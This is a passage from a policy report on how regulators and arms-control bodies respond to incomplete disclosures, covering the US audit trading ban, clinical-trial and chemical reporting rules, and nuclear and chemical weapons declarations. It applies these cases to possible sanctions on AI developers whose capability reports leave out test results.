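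| Outcome | Suspension, then about $2.1 million in penalties | Lawsuit pending | Replies under review |

*Position on 5 December 2026.*

Cruise's omission was unusually easy to prove because the DMV knew what had happened on one street on one evening, and could compare the footage it had first seen with the full version. Bonta has to establish what is missing from a set of incidents that nobody outside OpenAI knows in full, and OpenAI may not either. An official who suspects that a developer left out a biological weapons test faces a task of intermediate difficulty. The developer's records should show whether it ran the test, but the official has to obtain them first.

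A permit requirement also shifts the burden of delay onto the company. Cruise lost business every day until it satisfied the DMV, so it had a reason to produce evidence quickly. OpenAI can keep operating while it argues with California about documents, unless a court orders otherwise. A licensing system therefore makes it easier for regulators to act quickly, but it also makes their mistakes more expensive for the company.

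In all three cases, officials learned of a problem from someone else before they had the company's full account. Sanctions for incomplete reports depend heavily on detection, and these cases suggest that victims, journalists and other agencies do much of it. These groups are unlikely to notice when a report omits a laboratory test that harmed nobody, so whistleblowers and auditors with access to internal records would matter more for detecting such omissions.

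These cases are too few to support a success rate. They are well known because something went wrong in public, and they exclude omissions that nobody discovered. Each also involved an accident or an intrusion, so it is impossible to tell how officials would have responded to missing information alone. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is a partial contrast. It had no outside victim, and California's attorney general would not even confirm an investigation.

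There is also no way to tell whether the threat of sanctions made these companies more open. OpenAI disclosed more incidents after July, but it was also under pressure from reporters, outside researchers, customers and several governments at the time. A better test would be a case in which an authority found a gap in a capability report before any accident and demanded the missing result, so that the developer's later reports could be compared with that one.

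## Results from finance, medicine and chemicals

Regulators in finance, medicine and chemicals have dealt with missing information for years, and their experience shows how companies respond to different penalties. The threat of an automatic ban on share trading got American inspectors into audit firms that Chinese authorities had closed to them for more than a decade. US officials can fine researchers who don't report clinical trial results, but they rarely have, and many results are late or missing. European companies can't sell a chemical in quantity without filing safety data, so they file it, but officials who study the files closely often find gaps.

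### A trading ban over uninspected audits

A company that sells shares on a US exchange has to hire an auditor to check its accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects these auditors by reading their working papers. China long refused to let its inspectors read papers held on the mainland or in Hong Kong, citing national security.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. Under the original text on GovInfo, the US government's publications site, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) "shall prohibit" trading in a company's shares after three consecutive years in which the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor. The current text, also on GovInfo, reduces this to two years. The ban covers stock exchanges and over-the-counter trading, and the SEC must lift it once the company certifies that it has hired an auditor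 the PCAOB has inspected. If the company later uses an auditor the PCAOB cannot inspect, it faces a new ban of at least five years.

The trigger is only partly automatic, because the PCAOB first has to decide that a foreign authority's position prevents it from inspecting "completely". The SEC then lists the companies that used auditors in that jurisdiction. Each company has 15 business days to show that it doesn't belong on the list, according to the SEC's *Staff Statement on the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act*. After a second year on the list, the ban follows, and nobody has to show that the company's accounts are false.

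PCAOB (2021) announced its finding against mainland China and Hong Kong on 16 December 2021, and the SEC later identified 174 companies. The Senate had already voted to shorten the deadline from three years to two, so Chinese officials knew they might have less time than the law then allowed. On 26 August 2022 they signed an agreement to admit the inspectors.

The PCAOB didn't take the agreement on trust. PCAOB (2022) set out three conditions for complete access:

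- its staff alone choose which firms and audits to examine;
- they see the full working papers and keep what they need;
- they can interview anyone who worked on the audit.

More than 30 staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong testing these conditions on eight audits at two firms. They deliberately included some clients that China had treated as sensitive, such as large state-owned companies. As a further test, they set two dates for the transfer of documents, and China met both. The PCAOB withdrew its finding on 15 December 2022. Two weeks later Congress shortened the deadline anyway, so any future refusal would lead to a ban sooner.

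China won some protection for secrets. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chinese Companies Listed on Major U.S. Stock Exchanges* (2022) explains that Chinese regulators could mark data as restricted. A few inspectors still had view-only access to all of it and could decide on their own that the rest of the team needed it.

The inspections found real problems, so the missing information was clearly worth having. *The Cost of Potential Delisting of U.S.-Listed Chinese Companies*, a study of how the law affected share prices, reports serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits, compared with a usual rate of 20 to 35 per cent at the largest US firms. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because eight audits are a small sample and the inspectors chose them partly for their risk.

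The timing suggests that the threat led China to grant access, and the PCAOB credits the law. China may have had other reasons to settle in 2022, and there is no second case to compare it with. Still, years of negotiation without a deadline had failed, so the episode is the best available evidence that a trigger based on refused access can work.

#### What the threat cost

No company has lost its listing under the ban, but several left before it could apply to them. On 12 August 2022, two weeks before the agreement, five state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York exchange. A sixth had left in July. Together they were worth $341.3 billion, about a quarter of the value of all Chinese companies on the main US exchanges. The companies cited low trading volumes and administrative costs. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission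 thinks China's finance ministry probably made them leave to keep sensitive information away from American regulators.

If that is right, the trigger secured access to most companies and drove out some of those with the most to hide. The PCAOB can still investigate audits of those that left for the years when their shares traded in the United States.

Other departures provide little evidence about the law's effect. Of 13 privately owned Chinese companies that left over roughly the same six months, nine had broken the exchanges' own rules. The ride-hailing company DiDi left because its board believed the company couldn't otherwise get through a Chinese cybersecurity review.

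Share prices roughly show what investors expected. *The Cost of Potential Delisting of U.S.-Listed Chinese Companies* (2024) measured returns over the five trading days around each step, first against the whole US market and then against other Asian companies with US listings.

| Event | Return compared with the US market | Return compared with other Asian companies |
|---|---|---|
| Senators introduce the bill, March 2019 | 0.0% (not significant) | +1.0% (not significant) |
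| Senate passes it, May 2020 | −5.8% | 0.0% (not significant) |
| House passes it, 2 December 2020 | −6.3% | −7.0% |
| President signs it, 18 December 2020 | +2.1% | +3.9% |
| Inspection agreement, August 2022 | +3.0% | +2.2% |

The rise when the bill became law is odd because a ban had just become more likely. The study suggests that investors now expected China to give way. They may also have overreacted to the House vote two weeks earlier.

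The study's long-run figures are much larger. Between March 2019 and the end of 2022, the median Chinese company lost 76 per cent of its value, while the median company in the Asian comparison group gained 11 per cent. Most of that gap probably had causes other than the delisting threat. In 2021 the Chinese government cracked down on internet and private tutoring companies, many of which had listed in New York, and the study doesn't control for political causes. If the threat had caused most of the fall, share prices should also have risen by more than 2 or 3 per cent when it was removed, although investors may have expected the agreement or doubted that it would last.

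*Foregone Growth and Missing IPO* (Liu and Wu, 2025) makes a better comparison, between Chinese companies listed in the US and Chinese companies listed in Hong Kong. It uses a difference-in-differences design, which measures how much the gap between two groups changed after a rule was introduced. After the SEC adopted its final rules in December 2021, growth in the US group's inputs fell by 5 to 13 percentage points relative to the Hong Kong group, and growth in its operating results fell by 12 to 17 points. New Chinese companies coming to the US market also became smaller and weaker, with average proceeds falling 64 per cent further than in Hong Kong. The crackdown could still explain part of this if it hurt the US-listed companies more, but the effects varied with each company's risk of delisting, as one would expect if the law was responsible.

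The SEC's rules hurt US-listed Chinese companies less if they already had a second listing in Hong Kong. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2023) found in *From Wall Street to Hong Kong* that these companies' returns in the three months after the rules were 14.88 per cent higher than those of companies without a second listing there.

These losses fell on shareholders, many of them American investors whom Congress meant to protect. In *The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable (HFCA) Act*, Fried and Groswald Ozery (2024) argue that a mass delisting would force many investors to sell at depressed prices and let insiders at smaller companies buy them out cheaply. They also doubt that inspections stop the worst abuses, because insiders can hide fraud from an honest auditor and US courts can't reach them in China. They propose leaving existing listings alone and barring new ones from any country that blocks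 inspections.

Companies can also meet a rule's formal requirements by changing auditors. In *Do Chinese Firms Respond to U.S. Regulation with Compliance Shopping?*, Donley, Jiang and Reichelt studied Chinese companies that switched between local and foreign auditors from 2007 to 2022. Over the whole period, reporting quality generally improved when a company moved to a local auditor, so an auditor that the PCAOB can inspect isn't necessarily better.

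#### Since the agreement

The number of Chinese companies on major U.S. exchanges grew despite the threat. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chinese Companies Listed on Major U.S. Stock Exchanges* (2025) lists 286 companies worth $1.1 trillion as of March 2025, up from 262 worth $775.6 billion in September 2022.

The PCAOB must reconsider its position at least once a year, and its page *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* lists no finding in effect. In October 2026 its chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, became the first head of the PCAOB to visit mainland China when he went to Shanghai to watch inspectors at work. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that the American side repeated that it wouldn't lower its standards there. According to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026), Washington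 has meanwhile increased its scrutiny of the agreement.

Some politicians want to use the law for another purpose, to restrict Chinese companies with military links. In July two senior Republicans asked the SEC to do this and cited the act among its possible powers, as The Tribune's *US lawmakers seek curbs on Chinese companies trading in American markets* reports. China has less reason to keep admitting inspectors if its companies may lose their listings anyway.

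### Clinical trials and a fine that officials seldom threaten

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, a 2007 US law, sets reporting deadlines for some trials of drugs, biological products and medical devices. Organisers must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post summary results within 12 months of its primary completion date, as *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* explains. That date is when researchers collect the last data on the main outcome. The public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, had more than 500,000 studies in July 2024, and *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* notes that the law's requirements do not cover most of them.

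An organiser that misses the deadline can be fined up to $10,000, before adjustment for inflation. If it still hasn't filed 30 days after a formal notice, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can seek up to another $10,000 for each further day. Federal agencies can also withhold research grants. According to *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials*, the FDA could not in practice enforce the duty until a detailed rule in 2016.

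*Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers 4,209 trials that were due to report. Organisers had posted results on time for 41 per cent of them, and on time or late for 64 per cent. Companies complied more often than universities, and compliance hadn't improved since mid-2018.

Later figures are somewhat better. By 2024, about three-quarters of due trials had reported results, counting late reports, according to a public tracker from Goldacre's group. But in 2022 the US health department's inspector general reviewed 72 federally funded trials and found that about half had reported late or not at all, even though the government could have stopped their funding.

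The FDA first sends a private warning letter. It had sent several dozen before it issued its first formal notice, in April 2021, to the drug company Acceleron, which then filed the missing results. By 2024 it had issued only a handful of formal notices and no fines. Most organisers filed after getting a letter, but one that hasn't yet had a letter can wait for it, file within 30 days and pay nothing. The expected fine in the deterrence condition is therefore close to zero, however large the daily maximum is.

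#### How much the duty itself achieved

*Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval*, a before-and-after study of psychiatric and neurological drugs, found the largest improvement. Companies had posted results for 10 of the 101 supporting trials that the law didn't cover, and for all 41 that it did. They also published unfavorable results more reliably. Of the 29 earlier trials without a clearly positive result, companies left 10 unpublished and published 7 with a misleading interpretation. Under the new law, they published all six such trials in journals, only one with a misleading interpretation.

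The fines are not a good explanation for this. Every trial in the study supported a drug that the FDA approved, and a company that applies for approval has to certify that it has met its reporting duties. A company is unlikely to risk a product by leaving out results. DeVito's sample included many trials whose organisers were not seeking anything from the FDA, and far fewer of those trials reported. Other things also changed between the two periods, including medical journals' policies.

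Reporting can be very poor where no law requires it. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found in October 2020 that the universities had posted no results for about 90 per cent of the trials they should have reported under good practice. Only four of those overdue trials came under the US law. Universities report less than companies even when the law requires it, so comparing these figures with DeVito's exaggerates the law's effect, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. A federal court extended the legal duty to older trials in February 2020, which may have put more of the universities' trials in breach.

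Researchers who do file may still leave things out. *Reporting of statistically significant results at ClinicalTrials.gov* found that only half of completed trials with posted results gave an estimate of the treatment's effect or a p-value, the usual measure of statistical significance, for the first main outcome. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, compared registry entries with articles in leading journals and found at least one discrepancy in 74 per cent of late-stage trials. That comparison was possible because each trial had two public accounts, whereas a capability report usually has no second version to check it against.

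### Chemicals and "no data, no market"

Article 5 of REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, is headed "No data, no market". It bars a company from making or selling most substances in the EU in quantities of a tonne or more a year unless it has registered them. Registration requires more data as the tonnage rises, from basic physical properties to long-term animal studies.

The European Chemicals Agency checks each new registration file for completeness, normally within three weeks. If something is missing, it tells the company what to add and by when. If the company misses the deadline, the agency must reject the registration and keep the fee. This sanction is automatic after the cure period and applies before the product reaches the market, so a delay mostly hurts the company that submitted the incomplete file.

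But the regulation excludes the quality of the data from this check. Until the agency added checks by staff in 2016, software did the checking, and a company could pass by putting some text in each required field. Officials assess whether the data meet the legal requirements in a separate, slower process called the compliance check. In 2018 the agency completed 286 compliance checks and had to ask for more information in 211 of them, or 74 per cent. Officials choose files that look weak, so the rate for all files is probably lower. By the end of 2023 they had examined more than 15,000 registrations, about a fifth of the total.

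A company that fails a compliance check isn't automatically barred from the market. The agency sets a deadline for new studies, which can take years, and national authorities handle any penalty. In 2020, 13 years after REACH came into force, the response to a non-compliant file was still far weaker than the response to a missing one. That year the European Commission promised to propose revoking the registrations of companies whose files don't comply.

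#### US orders for new chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act requires a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical and to hand over any test data it has, but doesn't require it to run tests first. Under the original law, the company could go ahead after the review period unless the EPA acted, and the EPA could act for lack of data only if it also found a possible risk or substantial exposure. Companies responded much as the models of disclosure predict. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that only about 15 per cent of notices included any health or safety test data.

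Since Congress changed the law in 2016, the EPA has had to reach a decision on every new chemical before anyone can make it. If the information is "insufficient to permit a reasoned evaluation", the agency must issue an order restricting the chemical as far as necessary to protect against unreasonable risk. The order need not be a ban, so a company that knows little about its chemical can still sell it under restrictions. The order may require protective equipment for workers, prohibit releases into water or cap production until the company has supplied a particular study.

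The drawback has been delay. The Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that the EPA had finished fewer than one in ten reviews within 90 days over the previous six years. A company with good data can wait a long time behind companies with none, and an older, more harmful chemical may stay in use in the meantime.

### The four designs compared

| Rule | Certainty of a response | Severity | Delay | Harm to bystanders |
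|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on trading in shares | High once the PCAOB makes a finding | Loss of the US share market | Two years from finding to ban | High: shareholders lose money before any ban |
| Fines for missing trial results | Very low | Low at first, then rising daily | A year to report, then often much longer | Low from the fines; patients bear the cost of missing results |
| REACH registration | High for an absent item, low for poor data | No EU sales without registration | Weeks for an absent item, years for poor data | Moderate: buyers wait, and poor data may hide a hazard |
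| US orders for new chemicals | High, because the EPA must decide | Usually limits on use | 90 days in law, usually longer | Moderate: useful chemicals arrive late |

The severity of a sanction alone explains little about whether it worked. The FDA's daily fines could in theory grow without limit, yet organisers ignored the duty for years, while the trading ban changed a government's policy without ever taking effect. In finance and chemicals, as in California's dealings with Cruise, the company needed something from the authority that officials could withhold without starting a lawsuit.

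### How far AI resembles these fields

A chemical stays the same substance after registration, and laboratories have agreed methods for testing whether it irritates skin or harms fish. AI models lack that stability and their testers lack agreed methods, so a completeness check like REACH's would cover less. The compliance checks suggest that many files are deficient even when agreed tests exist. An official checking a capability report for completeness could confirm only that the developer had written something under "biological weapons".

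The audit law avoids this difficulty because its trigger depends on access. The PCAOB had to decide only whether its staff could choose the audits, read all the papers and question the people involved, not whether Chinese accounts were accurate. The trigger in an AI law could similarly depend on whether a model's evaluators can choose the tests, see the complete records and interview the staff who ran them. The two sides could disagree about what an inconclusive test meant and still agree that the evaluators had seen it. The view-only arrangement for Chinese data might also suit model weights or details of dangerous biology.

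The audit law's timetable would not suit AI models. Two years may be longer than a leading model stays on the market, and even a nine-week inspection is long for a developer with a launch date. The PCAOB also knew what a good audit looked like, whereas evaluators with full access to a model might still miss capabilities. Access would therefore show whether the developer was hiding something, but not whether the model was safe.

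Clinical trials offer another idea that doesn't depend on agreed measures. Researchers register a trial before it ends, so anyone can see when its results are overdue. If AI developers had to register a planned test of dangerous capabilities before running it, the developer that dropped its inconclusive biological weapons test would leave an entry with no result, and an official could see that the result was overdue. Developers run many small, informal tests and change them as they go, so a register could cover only the main ones. It also wouldn't expose a developer that planned no test. The US approach to new chemicals fits that case better. Under a similar rule, a developer with too little evidence could release its model only to selected customers, or without its most hazardous functions, until it had done the missing testing.

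Withdrawing a widely used model would hurt its customers, just as delisting a company hurts its shareholders. The AI counterpart of Fried and Groswald Ozery's proposal would be to let existing models keep running but bar the developer's next release. That would protect current users but would not address a danger in a model already on sale.

All these rules also depend on the company wanting access to a market. PetroChina and the other state-owned companies could do without a New York listing, and a large AI developer could keep its best model out of a country with strict reporting rules. A ban on sales would put no pressure on a developer that used the model only internally.

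## Arms control cases of incomplete declarations

When a government files an incomplete declaration about its weapons, other governments can bargain with it, impose sanctions on it or attack it, and they have tried all three since the early 1990s. They can't revoke a permit or stock exchange listing, as they could with a company. North Korea, Iraq, Syria and Iran each gave inspectors an incomplete account, and none of these disputes has yet ended with a declaration that inspectors accept as complete. South Korea's account also had a gap, but the International Atomic Energy Agency dealt with it in about three months.

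### Correctness and completeness

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises five nuclear powers. Every other member promises not to build nuclear weapons and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations, check its nuclear material. These checks are called safeguards.

A state begins by declaring all its nuclear material and facilities. IAEA training slides distinguish between the correctness and completeness of a declaration, both of which inspectors then have to verify. A declaration is correct if the listed material is where the state says it is, in the amounts stated. It is complete if the state has no other nuclear material. If a state declares 100 kilograms of uranium in one warehouse, inspectors can check correctness by weighing the uranium, but they cannot learn from that warehouse whether there is a second one.

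Safeguards agreements cover all of a state's nuclear material, declared or not. In practice, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can inspect and monitor only what the government has declared (Congressional Research Service, 2017). For decades, the agency mostly checked whether states' declarations were correct. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while under safeguards. The IAEA traces its later search for undeclared activity to that discovery and to events in North Korea. In 1997, its board approved the Additional Protocol, a model for a further agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access in states that accept it.

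Inspectors test completeness mainly by looking for inconsistencies. They check whether a state's nuclear waste matches the plutonium it declares, wipe surfaces for stray particles, and study satellite photographs. A mismatch shows that the declaration is incomplete, but often doesn't show what is missing or how much.

Inspectors report to the agency's director general, who reports to a board of 35 governments. If the board finds non-compliance, Article XII.C of the agency's statute requires it to tell all member states, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. Under Article 19 of the standard safeguards agreement, the board can also report a state if the agency can't verify that the state hasn't diverted material to weapons. Neither article requires evidence of a bomb, so missing information is enough for the board to report a state. The Security Council then decides whether to impose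 sanctions or authorise force, and any of its five permanent members can veto either.

*Understanding IAEA Safeguards*, a tutorial from the US nonprofit NTI, lists Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria as states that the IAEA's board has reported.

### North Korea, 1992 to 1994

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, and in May it declared about 90 grams of plutonium. It said it had separated this in a single run in 1990, from damaged fuel rods at the Yongbyon reactor. Inspectors swabbed equipment at the site and sampled the plutonium and the waste. One form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so the ratio of the two gives the date of separation. The samples indicated at least three runs between 1989 and 1991, and the waste didn't match the plutonium that North Korea had shown inspectors.

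The declaration was clearly incomplete, but the samples couldn't show whether the missing plutonium amounted to a few grams or enough for a bomb. US satellite photographs showed two nearby sites that looked like stores for waste from the undeclared runs. In February 1993 the agency's director general, Hans Blix, demanded a special inspection of both sites. The agency had never before used this power against a state's wishes. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military, and on 12 March it gave three months' notice that it would leave the NPT.

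The demand for missing information very probably caused this escalation. North Korea explicitly complained about the demand, though in its announcement it also blamed a joint US and South Korean military exercise. The board reported the country to the Security Council on 1 April. China resisted sanctions, and the Council only asked North Korea to reconsider. After direct talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect.

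In spring 1994 North Korea removed about 8,000 fuel rods from the reactor without letting inspectors set aside the ones that would have revealed its operating history. The United States prepared sanctions and considered bombing the site. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June, talks resumed, and in October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its reactor and its plutonium plant under IAEA monitoring in return for fuel oil and a promise of two modern reactors. It did not have to satisfy the IAEA about its first declaration until the key nuclear parts for those reactors were due, years later.

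The American negotiators had set the disclosure gap aside to stop North Korea from producing more plutonium. Their bargain resembles the US orders for new chemicals, which restrict a substance until the company supplies a study. The freeze at Yongbyon lasted eight years and collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea again announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Nobody outside the country has established how much plutonium it had made before 1992.

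### Iraq, 2002 to 2003

After the Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to declare and give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq lied at first and hid its biological weapons programme until 1995. Inspectors left in 1998. On 8 November 2002 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a "final opportunity" and 30 days to submit a "currently accurate, full, and complete declaration".

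Under paragraph 4 of Security Council Resolution 1441, "false statements or omissions" in Iraq's declaration would "constitute a further material breach" of its obligations only together with a failure to cooperate. The resolution did not specify the response to a breach. Inspectors and member states would report it to the Council "for assessment", and the Council would meet. The text also recalled earlier warnings of "serious consequences". The United States and Britain argued that a further breach revived the Council's 1990 authorisation of force against Iraq. France, Russia and China thought the Council would have to decide how to respond.

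Iraq delivered about 12,000 pages on 7 December. Blix, who now led the UN's inspectors in Iraq, found little new evidence in them. One of the largest gaps concerned chemical bombs. An Iraqi air force document suggested that Iraq had dropped about 6,500 fewer of them in its war with Iran than it had claimed, which left about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent unaccounted for. In February 2003 Blix warned the Council not to assume that the missing agent existed, but said that it might. In more than 700 inspections, his teams found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and some empty chemical warheads, but no stockpile.

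Blix asked for months more time. The United States and Britain gave up seeking a second resolution and invaded on 20 March. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. The group found only small numbers of old, abandoned munitions.

Iraq's central claim, that it had no such weapons left, was therefore true, and the adverse inference that the United States and Britain drew from the gaps was wrong. Iraq had destroyed many of the weapons in secret and without proper records, so in 2003 it was digging up bomb fragments to show inspectors what it had destroyed 12 years earlier. Its earlier lies had made even accurate statements hard to believe. Saddam Hussein also had a reason to leave some doubt. After his capture, he told an FBI interviewer that he had feared looking weak to Iran.

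A better declaration from Iraq might not have prevented the war. According to leaked minutes of a British meeting in July 2002, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service came back from Washington with the impression that military action was "now seen as inevitable". That was more than four months before Iraq filed its declaration. The declaration may have mattered most to the governments that still needed persuading.

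### Syria after 2013

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people and the United States had threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation removed from the country by June 2014. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, then sent a team to examine the declaration.

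Samples contained traces of chemical agents that Syria hadn't declared, and its explanations kept changing. Over the next decade the team raised 26 issues. Syria amended its declaration repeatedly, but 19 were still open when Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. Some involved large quantities of chemicals that Syria may never have declared.

In 2013, Security Council Resolution 2118 committed the Council to impose coercive measures if Syria didn't comply. The Council never imposed any, and in 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions over chemical attacks. The OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, more than seven years after the original declaration. No government attacked Syria merely because its declaration was incomplete. The United States launched missile strikes in 2017, and again with Britain and France in 2018, in response to the reported use of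 chemical weapons.

The suspicion was justified in this case. UN and OPCW investigators concluded that government forces had used sarin in April 2017, long after Syria had supposedly given up its stock. Assad's successors let inspectors in, and in 2025 the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have been linked to chemical weapons, several times the number Assad had declared. Monash Lens' *Israel's attack on Iran* notes that Israel also struck Syrian chemical weapons facilities in 2024. Such strikes can destroy evidence of what a government left out of its declaration, along with the weapons themselves.

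The slow response to Syria's incomplete declaration did serious harm, though the original agreement still led to the destruction of most of a large arsenal without an invasion. A quicker sanction might have exposed the rest sooner. But Russia would probably have blocked it, and by 2014 Assad's government was fighting for survival and had little more to fear from a fine or a trade ban.

### Iran and the finding of 12 June 2025

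The dispute over Iran's declaration concerned old nuclear work. Inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at places Iran had never declared as nuclear sites, and spent years asking how they got there. Iran maintained that it had declared everything. The IAEA board's resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), names three sites, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, and records the agency's conclusion that they had belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. Iran had kept unknown nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad until 2018, when it was removed. The agency couldn't tell whether the missing material had been used up, had become mixed with declared stock or was still outside its control.

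On 12 June 2025 the board voted 19 to three, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance. It separately found that the agency couldn't verify that Iran hadn't diverted material to weapons, but put off the report to the Security Council that the statute requires. According to UN Geneva (2025), Iran reportedly responded by announcing a new enrichment plant and more production of enriched material. Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next morning, and the United States joined nine days later.

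#### Whether the finding led to the attack

Iran's government says that the resolution gave Israel its pretext. A foreign ministry spokesman quoted in the Jerusalem Post accused the agency of being a partner in a war of aggression. Capocci's *How an Atomic Energy Agency report helped give Israel political cover* argues more mildly that the finding helped Israel defend its actions.

Israel's planning makes it unlikely that the vote caused the attack. In Ynetnews' *Netanyahu*, the Israeli prime minister says that in November 2024 he ordered the destruction of Iran's nuclear programme, and that the operation was first due in late April 2025. Shih, Strobel and Mekhennet, in *Benjamin Netanyahu decided on Iran war last year*, report that senior Israeli officials had decided by March to strike by June at the latest, with or without American help, because they expected Iran to have rebuilt its air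 defences by the second half of the year. Israel delayed the operation because President Trump told Netanyahu that he was opening direct talks with Iran. If Israel had been waiting for a finding of non-compliance, it wouldn't have scheduled the operation for April.

The exact date is harder to explain. Netanyahu said he had chosen it only two weeks earlier, which was still before the vote. However, the director general had circulated the critical report behind the resolution on 31 May, so Israel could anticipate the finding. BESA Center's *The Israel–Iran War* suggests instead that Israel waited for the 60 days Trump had given Iran to reach an agreement, which ran out on 12 June. Most of this evidence comes from Israeli officials, who had reasons to present the war as long planned and unavoidable. Still, Shih and colleagues report that months before the vote, US intelligence agencies had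 warned of a strike in the first half of 2025.

The finding did lend Israel some political support. Al Jazeera's *Why Iran conflict has raised new questions about IAEA’s credibility* notes that Israel didn't use the resolution to justify the attack, but that its foreign ministry had welcomed it as confirming a "systematic clandestine nuclear weapons programme". The board had made no such finding, and the undeclared programme in its text had ended two decades earlier. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told CNN that inspectors had no indication of a systematic effort to build a weapon. He said the agency's findings "cannot serve as a basis for any military action" (Ynetnews, *IAEA chief, after Iran threat*) and called it "absolutely absurd" to treat a report as permission for an attack (The National, 2025).

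The gap in Iran's disclosures may have mattered more than the board's finding about it. One Israeli official told Shih and colleagues that the operation was necessary because Iran might build a weapon without anyone noticing. That fear would have existed however the board voted. The finding seems to have come before the attack and made it somewhat easier to justify, without causing it. But it seems to have prompted a smaller escalation, since Iran reportedly responded by announcing plans to expand enrichment.

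The attack also left inspectors knowing much less. Before it, they could regularly measure Iran's declared uranium, and the unexplained material dated mostly from a programme that had ended. Afterwards they lost track of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Danny Citrinowicz, a former Israeli military intelligence officer, said that with a negotiated agreement "we would at least have less unknowns".

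### The return of UN sanctions

The sanctions that returned in September 2025 had a different legal basis from the June finding. A 2015 agreement had lifted them in return for limits on Iran's nuclear work. Trump abandoned the agreement in 2018, and Iran later broke its limits. Under the "snapback" mechanism in Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, a party could restore the sanctions by complaining of serious violations. The sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Because the vote was on continuing relief, a single veto would have restored the sanctions rather than blocked them.

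France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the 30-day process for restoring UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*. They offered to postpone the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its safeguards obligations and dealt with its stock of highly enriched uranium. Iran and the IAEA signed an arrangement in Cairo on 9 September for restarting inspections, but the three countries objected that it set no dates for access to the bombed sites. On 19 September, only four of the Security Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and the sanctions returned on 28 September.

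Snapback came closer to being automatic than any other trigger in these disputes. Russia and China couldn't stop it, as its drafters intended, but it didn't produce the missing information. Davenport (2025), in *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, reports that Iran said it would suspend the Cairo arrangement but promised to stay in the NPT. In November the board passed another resolution demanding information about the uranium, and Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, writes that this prompted Iran to cancel the arrangement formally.

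The Europeans' right to restore the sanctions was also due to expire in October 2025, so they had to use it before then or lose it, even if the talks needed more time. They could not restore only some of the sanctions or hold the threat in reserve. A drafter who wants a trigger to encourage bargaining should probably avoid both the expiry date and the all-or-nothing choice.

Governments still disagree about whether the UN sanctions on Iran are in force. According to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), China, Russia and Iran hold that the matter ended when Resolution 2231 expired in October 2025, while the Europeans and their allies hold that snapback was valid and revived every earlier measure. The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) reports that the committee meant to oversee the sanctions has no chair or panel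 of experts. China and Russia couldn't use their vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning, but they can still make them hard to enforce.

### Iran since the sanctions returned

Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. A ceasefire followed on 8 April and a memorandum on ending the war on 18 June, according to Global Times' *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). The memorandum allowed 60 days for a final agreement on the nuclear programme and sanctions, and the two sides missed that deadline in August. Missing information was at most one motive for the new war. US defence secretary Pete Hegseth suggested another motive, revenge for an alleged plot to kill Trump, according to Air Force Times' *Trump approved Iran operation after Netanyahu argued for joint killing of Khamenei*.

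The IAEA's statute requires its board to report to the Security Council, as the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) stresses. The board, meanwhile, postponed its report in June, September and November 2025 and in March and June 2026, each time to give Iran another opportunity to cooperate. The June 2026 text, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), expressed regret over a year without access and said only that the board stood ready to act. In effect, the board gave Iran a cure period that no rule provided for, and Iran's cooperation got worse over those 15 months.

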